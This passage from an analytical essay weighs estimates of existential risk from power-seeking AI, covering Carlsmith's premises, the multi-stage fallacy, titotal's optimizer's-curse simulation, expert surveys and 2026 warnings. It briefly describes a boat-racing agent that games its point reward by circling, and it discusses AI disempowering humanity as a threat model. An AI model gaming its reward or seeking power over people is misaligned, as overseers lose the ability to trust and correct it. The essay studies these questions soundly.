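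Carlsmith also replied that some claims do require many things to go right, or wrong. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be broken into parts. He thought the case for AI catastrophe has at least two or three separate parts, since someone must build the AI, aligning it must be hard, and people must then fail to stop it. He found it hard to see how the date when AI arrives would be strongly connected with how hard it is to align. He conceded that a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power might go together more often than he had allowed, and he was considering a higher probability for that premise.

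Jeff Kaufman also answered Yudkowsky, who had used Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics works as his worst example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agreed that people can misuse the method. Carlsmith cited this exchange and pointed out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. A forecaster who guesses the final probability directly may not notice how many things have to happen.

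### Which side gets the list of conditions?

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had listed conditions for catastrophe when he could have listed conditions for survival. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival.

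Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. If it had an even chance in those cases, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.5 × 77.5%, or 61%. The same correction applies to his own list, because an AI catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. The full calculation is

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises) + P(catastrophe without all six).

Carlsmith thought the second term would add perhaps one or two percentage points. His example was a company that accidentally deploys a dangerous system that never looked attractive to use. Soares expected more catastrophes of this sort. Neither list is misleading if its author also estimates what happens when a condition fails. Carlsmith and Soares disagree here more about AI than about the arithmetic.

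Lifland thought that asking how catastrophe happens makes people underestimate the number of actors. For example, if 20 companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that seeks power, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A reviewer who imagines one typical company might give that premise much too low a probability. This is a reason to reconsider premises three and four, but it supports a higher estimate only if there are many companies and their mistakes are fairly independent.

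### How large is the downward bias?

Answering the charge that the method inflates the figures requires knowing the size of the bias as well as its direction. The best data come from 21 superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment asked to review Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work. The forecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. Their final medians were 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe.

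Carlsmith (2023) pointed out in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the panel's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.2%. The panel's median for the overall probability was 1%, five times as high. The multi-stage fallacy may explain some of the gap.

The gap could also arise if every forecaster were consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability of two steps. Ann gives them 90% and 10%, Bob gives them 10% and 90%, and Cara gives both 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%, a ninth of the median product. A proper test would compare each forecaster's product with the same person's direct estimate. The survey did ask forecasters whether the two differed,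 and in which direction.

Three of the reviewers' and authors' estimates allow a comparison within one person's own answers.

| Estimator | Six steps multiplied | Other estimate | Other estimate ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6%, from three steps | 0.9 |
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three steps | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65%, overall | 1.5 |
| Superforecaster panel | 0.2% | 1%, overall | 5 |

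The largest personal gap is Kokotajlo's, but his 65% may include catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. On this evidence, multiplying the probabilities of the steps lowers estimates somewhat, probably by a factor of less than five. As long as Carlsmith gives timelines 65%, correcting his other premises can't raise his total for the scenarios on his list above 65%, about 13 times his original estimate.

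The panel's answers also don't suggest that the true figure is far above 5%. The superforecasters' medians imply about 42% for the first three premises together, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but only 0.5% for the last three, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The forecasters thus thought misaligned systems more likely than he did, but expected people to contain them. Their direct estimate, which avoids the multiplication, was 1%, a fifth of his. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards it, mainly because their written arguments did not persuade him.

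The panel's answers to a separate question implied a higher figure. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive by 2070. If it does, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Together, these figures imply a risk of at least 2.4%. That isn't directly comparable with 1%, because the question allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and defines the technology differently. But it shows that one group can give noticeably different figures depending on how the question is divided.

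The multi-stage fallacy therefore partly answers the charge that Carlsmith's method inflates his estimate, since the method is biased downward. It does much less to rebut Thorstad's own estimate, because people who avoid extreme probabilities would not write 0.1% or 0.5%. Thorstad may still have revised too little after supposing that alignment is hard, which he gave a 1 in 1,000 chance. If something he thought so unlikely turned out to be true, he should trust the view of AI behind that estimate less, and 0.5% for disempowerment looks too confident.

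Correcting that would still leave Thorstad's total far below Carlsmith's. If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, his total would rise 80-fold to about 1 in 57,000, but Carlsmith's would still be about 2,900 times higher. Even if Thorstad treated the last three premises as certain, his total would be only 0.015%. To raise his estimate to 5%, a defender has to dispute the 0.1% for alignment difficulty with evidence about AI.

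Carlsmith also named two influences that could push his figure up. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that their authors did not discuss. And the people he talked with most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers but found this difficult. His low-end and high-end sensitivity tests gave roughly 1% and 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

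### titotal's simulation

The argument for an upward bias is more dramatic. titotal built a simulation of a researcher who honestly examines a hundred threats and reports the worst one. It works in four steps:

1. The computer draws a true probability of extinction for each of 100 threats from a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million. Under this rule, threats that are ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
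2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. An error is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, and about 68% of estimates land within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. It ranks the threats by their estimates and picks the highest.
4. It repeats this several thousand times and compares the top estimate with the truth.

The median overestimate was by a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity, but its true probability was 0.00002%.

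Random error explains the size of the result. The largest of 100 random errors is usually about two and a half standard deviations above the average. Here one standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error inflates its estimate about 100,000 times. The true dangers have a standard deviation of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, so about 95% of the variation among the estimates is noise, and a threat ranks at the top mainly because its error is large.

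The settings matter a great deal:

| Settings | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Main version | 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | 1 million times |
| Estimates 1,000 times too low on average | 10 times |
| Exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | over 100 times |
| Exponent of 3, 1,000 threats and errors of three orders | 1 trillion times |

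Each extra order of magnitude in the typical error multiplies the overestimate by roughly 100, while raising the exponent from 2 to 4 makes little difference. The top estimate can also be too low, either when several settings favour underestimation at once (few threats, small errors, a long tail of very dangerous threats and a strong bias towards optimism) or when a single setting is extreme, such as estimates that are a million times too low on average.

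A second version compares fifty well-studied threats, whose estimates have errors of one order of magnitude, with fifty speculative threats, whose estimates have errors of two. The true dangers in both groups follow the same distribution. In the median run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, although the well-studied threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If his AI estimate is much noisier than his nuclear estimate, the curse alone could produce a gap that large, though titotal did not claim that Ord should reverse his ranking.

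This version also affects the choice between causes. One commenter observed that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the top-ranked threat is still the best choice on average, no matter how inflated its figure is. If some estimates are noisier than others, a threat with a lower estimate from a well-studied field can be the better choice.

### Do the settings produce the result?

The commenter dan.pandori thought that the assumptions fully explained the answer, because they gave the true threats too narrow a range and the errors too wide a range. If real threats differ enough, a researcher can make large errors and still rank the right one first.

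titotal responded with the run in which the exponent and the errors are both 1.5. In one example from that run, the most dangerous threat was ten million times worse than the least dangerous, and the ranking still overestimated the top threat by a factor of 10,000. The median over many runs was above 100. That answers the complaint about range fairly well, but it also cuts the headline figure by a factor of several hundred. An overestimate of 100 times would put Ord's 1 in 10 for AI at 1 in 1,000. Many people would still consider that alarming.

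Little evidence supports applying a power law to extinction threats. Power laws describe the sizes of earthquakes, wars, wildfires and terrorist attacks, at least over some range, and titotal reasoned that the danger of extinction might follow one too. But those patterns compare large and small events of one kind. They don't show how the probability of extinction varies between asteroids, viruses and AI, and titotal said the argument was most likely to fail here. However, a distribution with fewer very dangerous threats would make the curse worse.

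Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out threats that really are very dangerous. The model's settings support this objection. With 100 threats, an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million, the chance that even one threat has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000. titotal chose the minimum so that the simulated top estimates would resemble published ones. It determines how dangerous the top threat really is, but does not affect the size of the overestimate. A reader who thinks one threat in a hundred might plausibly carry a 5% risk has rejected the model's prior, and the simulation gives no reason to change that view.

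The size of the errors is easier to examine, because titotal took it from the spread of experts' answers. The twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report offer a rough check. If overall estimates stated as limits are treated as equal to those limits, the standard deviation is 2.0 orders of magnitude, the same as the simulation's setting. Without Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, it is 0.8. The largest of 100 errors would then typically be a factor of about 100, and the usual overestimate would be no larger. Excluding two of the twelve reviewers therefore reduces the curse from enormous to moderate. Even the smaller figure measures only how much the reviewers disagree, and they could agree closely and still be wrong.

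### Shared errors and fresh estimates

Averaging reduces noise, so defenders can reply that the case for worrying about AI no longer depends on one person's guess. If 16 people make independent errors of two orders of magnitude, the average of the logarithms of their estimates is off by only half an order. Jack_S added that many people had identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone had ranked threats. He named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Chinese researchers from different intellectual traditions. He thought it extraordinary to suppose they had all absorbed one community's early mistake without judging the arguments on their merits.

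titotal gives just such an account of how the error might have spread. Yudkowsky rated a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat in 1999, turned to AI in the early 2000s, and influenced a community that later overlapped heavily with effective altruism. If an early overestimate spread through that community, many later estimates would contain the same error. People with high estimates might also be more likely to stay and recruit others, while sceptics drifted away.

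How much this matters depends on how much of the error people share. Suppose half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared mistake. The average of 16 estimates would then have an error of about 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 0.5, and adding more people would never bring it below 1.4. Titotal's history makes it plausible that people share some error, but doesn't show how much, and it explains the concern among effective altruists better than it explains Hinton's or Bengio's.

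Another defence is that the curse doesn't apply to someone who estimates only one risk, as Carlsmith's report does for AI, because they haven't ranked anything. titotal replied that people ask for estimates of AI risk, and not of supervolcano risk, because others have already ranked AI as serious. That is true, but the earlier ranking doesn't necessarily affect the new estimate. A teacher who retests the pupil with the best mark should expect a lower second mark, because luck probably helped with the first. Selecting that pupil doesn't inflate the second mark, provided that the luck on the two days is independent. Similarly, a new assessment of the top-ranked threat avoids the curse unless it repeats the errors that put the threat there.

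Carlsmith's assessment was not very independent, because many of his friends and colleagues already shared the concern. The superforecasters' estimate was more independent, since Good Judgment chose them for their forecasting record. Their 1% is a tenth of Ord's 1 in 10, although it covers a shorter period and a narrower class of catastrophe. A tenfold drop fits a modest curse better than one that inflates estimates by a factor of 50,000. It doesn't rule out the larger factor, because the panel was responding to a report that argued for the danger and may have adopted some of the same mistakes.

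Titotal doubted that discussion could remove such mistakes. If the first estimate is 50,000 times too high and debate lowers it by a factor of 100, it is still 500 times too high. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, few participants changed their minds, even though they were paid for persuasive reasoning.

### Correcting a noisy estimate

Titotal compared lowering a probability on statistical grounds alone, without learning anything new about the threat, to bidding at an auction. The winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so experienced bidders offer less than their own valuation. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes a similar adjustment. It cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because much of the case depended on one trial. Titotal looked for a comparable correction in published estimates of existential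 risk and found none. Carlsmith's allowance for the poor record of detailed forecasts is somewhat similar, but he did not say how large it was.

The standard correction is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate back towards the prior. Suppose a researcher thinks that a typical threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A new analysis puts one threat at 1 in 10, which is four orders higher. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the researcher should move this fraction of the distance towards the new estimate:

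*w* = (prior spread)² / ((prior spread)² + (typical error)²).

With a typical error of two orders of magnitude, *w* is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the researcher moves 0.8 orders of magnitude out of the four, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 16,000.

| Typical error, in orders of magnitude | Fraction moved | Middle value | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 1 in 63 | 1 in 37 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 270 |
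| 2 | 20% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 3,700 |

The same analysis therefore supports anything from 1 in 37 to 1 in 3,700, depending on how accurate the researcher thinks it is. The prior matters just as much. If its spread were two orders of magnitude instead of one, the middle value with an error of two orders would be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 16,000.

The average is the right figure for someone who wants a single credence, and high values again dominate it. Using the average also makes the simulation's main result less extreme. Under the simulation's main settings, a threat with an estimate of 1 in 30 has a median of about 1 in 2.6 million but an average of about 1 in 51,000. Someone who accepted all of titotal's assumptions should therefore divide the estimate by about 1,700, rather than by 50,000 or more.

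An estimate that has already been shrunk toward a prior by the right amount needs no further cut for ranking highest. Ord could therefore answer the charge that his method inflates his figures by showing that they include this shrinkage. But he recommended starting from an overall impression of each danger, and he did not separate that impression from a prior for threats in general or say how large its error might be. His critics also need evidence for the prior and the error they choose, because some reasonable-looking choices cut an estimate by a factor of about 1,000 and others by a factor of four.

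## The reply that critics underweight expert concern

If one researcher's estimate is too noisy to trust, a defender can cite the views of thousands of specialists instead. Many people who build or study AI systems assign a substantial probability to a catastrophe, and their judgement is evidence about the danger because they know the technology better than most philosophers do. A critic who puts the risk near zero therefore has to explain why so many informed people are wrong.

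Expert concern can justify investigating a risk without supporting a precise estimate of it. If a third of the engineers who know a building say that its roof might fail, the owner should have it inspected, even if none of them could defend an estimate of 5% over one of 0.1%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the best-known surveys of AI researchers, writes that their answers disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, but that readers should treat the numbers as rough estimates. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is and advised readers to treat the arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof".

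Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 needs more support, and how much expert concern can provide depends on how often experts worry about dangers that never arrive. Suppose a critic starts at 1 in 100,000 and assumes that widespread concern would certainly precede a real catastrophe. The critic should raise that estimate only to 1 in 50,000 if half of all harmless technologies provoke the same concern, but to about 1 in 1,000 if 1 in 100 of them do. Estimating the real rate would require a count of past false alarms, which a survey of AI researchers can't provide.

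### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Defenders usually cite the 2023 round. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported its results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The team wrote to about 20,000 people and had a 15% response rate. It paid respondents $50, and its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk.

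AI Impacts asked all respondents a question about extremely bad outcomes. It also asked each of them one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| Chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
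| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |

The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, so the answer is stable. But the responses aren't fully consistent. The group asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely.

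The choice of average matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the 1,321 answers to the general question had a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Ord's 10% lies between the median and the mean.

Grace admits that it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. Some wrote about dangers other than extinction, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for little of the probability. This ambiguity matters less for comparisons with Ord's table than for headlines about everyone dying, because the table covers existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment.

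### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Self-selection could distort the result, because 85% of the invited researchers did not reply. Half of the respondents gave estimates of 5% or more. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only a quarter of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and the true median would be lower.

Grace has good evidence that committed worriers did not distort the results. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, which means few quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the share who work on AI safety is probably no higher than roughly that. Among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", whom she examined separately, the median was also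 5%.

That last result helps her answer the charge of bias, but it weakens the appeal to expertise. Someone who has at most discussed the subject a few times is an expert on neural networks but not on whether AI will end civilisation. If such people give the same median as the full sample, the 5% may not depend much on specialist knowledge. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This could mean that studying the danger gives people good reason to believe in it, or that people who already find it plausible study it more.

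Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about the survey team's ties to effective altruism. Grace joked that she could denounce the movement, and pointed out that she had written a long piece on the counterarguments. In 2022 she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, with no systematic effect on how many people replied. This counts against the idea that the team's name drew in its sympathisers, though it was not a controlled experiment.

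A sample taken without such precautions can give very different results. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about the risk than their colleagues who don't.

### When 5% becomes 1 in 15 million

The estimates face a harder problem, because small changes in a question can change the answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an experiment on the public. When researchers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times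 lower.

Grace doubts that her respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny chance. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that answers to the second wording may be no more reliable than ordinary ones.

Her first point is persuasive about mistakes in writing down a figure, but respondents may have had no settled figure in mind, in which case their answers depended largely on the form of the question. This doesn't favour the critics' low numbers, because the examples about lightning may have lowered the estimates as much as the percentage scale raised them. The experiment reduces the weight of any figure that people produce in a few seconds, which also reduces the burden on a critic who disagrees with it.

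### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Newer projects give experts more time and a clearer question. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 with 339 experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote out their reasons.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow-progress scenario, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

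| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row concerns a different event from Ord's 10%. Humanity could lose a tenth of its members and recover. It could also permanently lose control of its future without mass deaths, an outcome that Ord would count but this panel's question leaves out.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a much lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts run in late 2025. Harm could count as catastrophic if it meant a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as usual. The highest figure was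 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Someone who quoted these results in defence of Ord's table would be using "catastrophe" in a different sense from Ord's. Saeri and colleagues also warned that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than about one in four, even though 50 deaths is a far lower bar. Heavy overlap among the 18 risks would explain some of the gap, as would the fact that the Delphi experts could count intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. Experts may also give higher totals when asked to consider one danger after another.

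Other recent surveys measure concern without putting a probability on extinction. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threats were not what worried them most. AI Impacts objects that this survey's response rate was only 4%. In any case, the two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

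In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is strong evidence of concern, but someone might support a slowdown at a risk of 0.1% as readily as at 10%.

### Knowing AI and forecasting society

Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how the systems work and partly on how companies, governments and the public respond. AI researchers are experts mainly on how the systems work, and interviews with 25 leading researchers suggest that they disagree even about that (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics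 were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared specialists with skilled general forecasters. The participants were 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and related subjects, and 80 superforecasters, most of whom had earned that title by predicting geopolitical events. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say about the distant future.

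*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction from AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, about an eightfold difference.

Both medians are thousands of times higher than Thorstad's 0.00002%, though his figure covers a shorter period and a somewhat different event. Against a figure that low, the reply about expert concern is a strong, direct answer to the charge that the estimates are too high. A critic who holds such a figure can't just prefer the forecasters to the specialists, because he has to explain why the typical member of each group is wrong. He would have some support among the superforecasters, a quarter of whom gave answers too small to see on the published graph.

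The same results give Ord much less support. The AI experts' 3% is less than a third of his 1 in 10, and his estimate is 26 times the superforecasters' figure. His wider definition of catastrophe could explain some of the gap, but a defender would have to argue that AI is several times more likely to disempower humanity than to kill it.

Months of argument did little to close the gap between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive exercise, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. People worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly twenty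 percentage points by only about one.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed far more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. So the sceptics also thought advanced AI could do serious harm. Much of the dispute was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be, and knowledge of neural networks alone can't settle those questions.

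Narayanan and Kapoor think both groups' figures may be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief may also make it easier for them to imagine AI destroying it. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so it may attract people who already worry about extinction. These are plausible reasons to lower the medians, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate by how much.

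They also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. This argument is weaker, because under that rule people get the best expected score by reporting their honest average. A forecaster equally torn between 0.01% and 1% should report about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range but also the correct credence.

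### Carlsmith's reasons for not deferring

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the risk at 1%, compared with his original 5%. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith gave three reasons for moving only slightly towards their estimate. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers without arguments that he found persuasive, especially on long-term questions, where forecasters' track records are weaker evidence. And his estimate already took into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

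Each reason is respectable, but a critic can use the first two too. Thorstad has read the arguments of worried AI researchers and remains unpersuaded, and those researchers have no track record on long-term questions either. A defender who declines to defer to the superforecasters on these grounds can't then insist that critics defer to the AI Impacts median, and deferring only to the group that agrees with them adds nothing to the arguments they already had.

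Carlsmith recognized much of this himself. He wrote that if higher numbers from the forecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less so. Suppose his estimate is 5% and he thinks there is a 30% chance that the panel's will be higher. If a higher estimate would move him to 8%, a lower one must move him to about 3.7%, because his present estimate has to equal the weighted average of his possible future ones: 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 3.7% ≈ 5%. The more confidently he expected the panel to disagree, the less its disagreement should move him. That makes his third reason a good one, though he admitted he hadn't written down a prediction beforehand.

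He also conceded that the forecasters' skill may lie in weighing considerations that everyone already knows. If so, their essays would contain no new argument and the number would be the useful part, which undercuts his first reason. He said the panel had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, as had financial markets and academic economists, who mostly don't expect AI to cause explosive growth.

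### What happened to the forecasts about AI

Carlsmith's doubts about the forecasters' record now have some support. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had built their record mainly on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

Some people who worry about AI have forecast its recent progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

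Superforecasters have since changed their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

All this is a reason to trust specialists over superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to trust them on the risk of catastrophe. As with Karnofsky's forecasts, the arrival of highly capable AI is only part of the question. If the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had been certain that AGI would arrive, their implied risk of 2.4% would have risen only to 6%.

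Faster progress could also raise the second probability, because people would have less time to prepare. The 2026 expert panel's estimates include both effects, and its median risk by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% from 2022 by five gives 1.9%, fairly close to the AI experts' 3%. Underestimating progress could therefore explain much of the disagreement in the tournament.

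It can't explain much of their disagreement, because Thorstad was already more confident than Carlsmith that such systems will arrive. Raising Thorstad's 75% to 100% would increase his total by only a third. His total is low because of his answers on alignment and containment, and faster progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about either.

The 2026 panel gives some evidence that forecasters who underestimated AI are not complacent about its dangers in general, though a defender might suspect they are. The median superforecaster saw a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the median expert's 62%. In 2022, superforecasters doubted that such harm would grow until it killed everyone, and no forecast that has come due so far tests that doubt.

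The experts did not become clearly more pessimistic over those four years. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. The 2026 panel gave 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The panels had different members, so this doesn't show that anyone became less worried, but it doesn't support the idea that surprise at AI's abilities has raised expert estimates of catastrophe.

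### The warnings of 2026

Individual warnings have nonetheless become much more urgent. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the development of automated AI research. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the estimate after a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar concerns. The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey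 Hinton has also warned that people may lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

People at AI companies may have seen systems that outsiders haven't, so their concern carries weight that the 2023 survey lacked. But journalists report alarming estimates more readily than reassuring ones, so headlines are a worse sample than even a survey with a low response rate. The estimates also differ in the periods and conditions they specify, so averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't coordinate a slowdown.

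The specialists' reasons are more useful to the debate than their level of alarm. One is that training can reward the wrong behaviour. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for points, so it steered in circles to keep collecting them. Researchers can test whether more capable systems do similar things, and the results would bear directly on Thorstad's 0.1% figure for the difficulty of alignment.

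Warnings with short deadlines are also easier to check than Ord's table. If three years pass safely without regulation or a slowdown, that will be evidence for a sceptic's near-zero estimate over Williams's 70%, because a safe outcome was more than three times as likely on the sceptic's estimate.

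## Replies that offer evidence about a particular risk

Evidence about a danger can answer critics more directly than anyone's opinion of it. If a researcher explains how a hotter climate, an engineered virus or an AI system could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, readers can check the explanation even if they don't trust the researcher. Defenders have to provide this evidence separately for each danger, and they have done it much better for some than for others.

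### Climate change

Thorstad began by challenging Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate of existential risk from climate change. He thought it much too high, and drew much of his case from a book-length report that John Halstead began in 2021 as part of the research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. A forum reader complained that Thorstad was only judging one effective altruist against another, and should have looked at climate research outside the movement. But Halstead's report is useful evidence because he shares much of Ord's outlook. He thinks the dangers from AI, pandemics and nuclear war are much higher than people commonly recognise, so a general reluctance to believe in catastrophes can't explain his low figure for climate.

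Halstead estimated emissions, then the warming they would cause, then the damage. He put the most likely warming under current policy at about 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels, the chance of 4°C at about 5%, and the chance of 6°C, which had once seemed to be over 10%, at well below 1%. If people burned all recoverable fossil fuels, which he found hard to imagine, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

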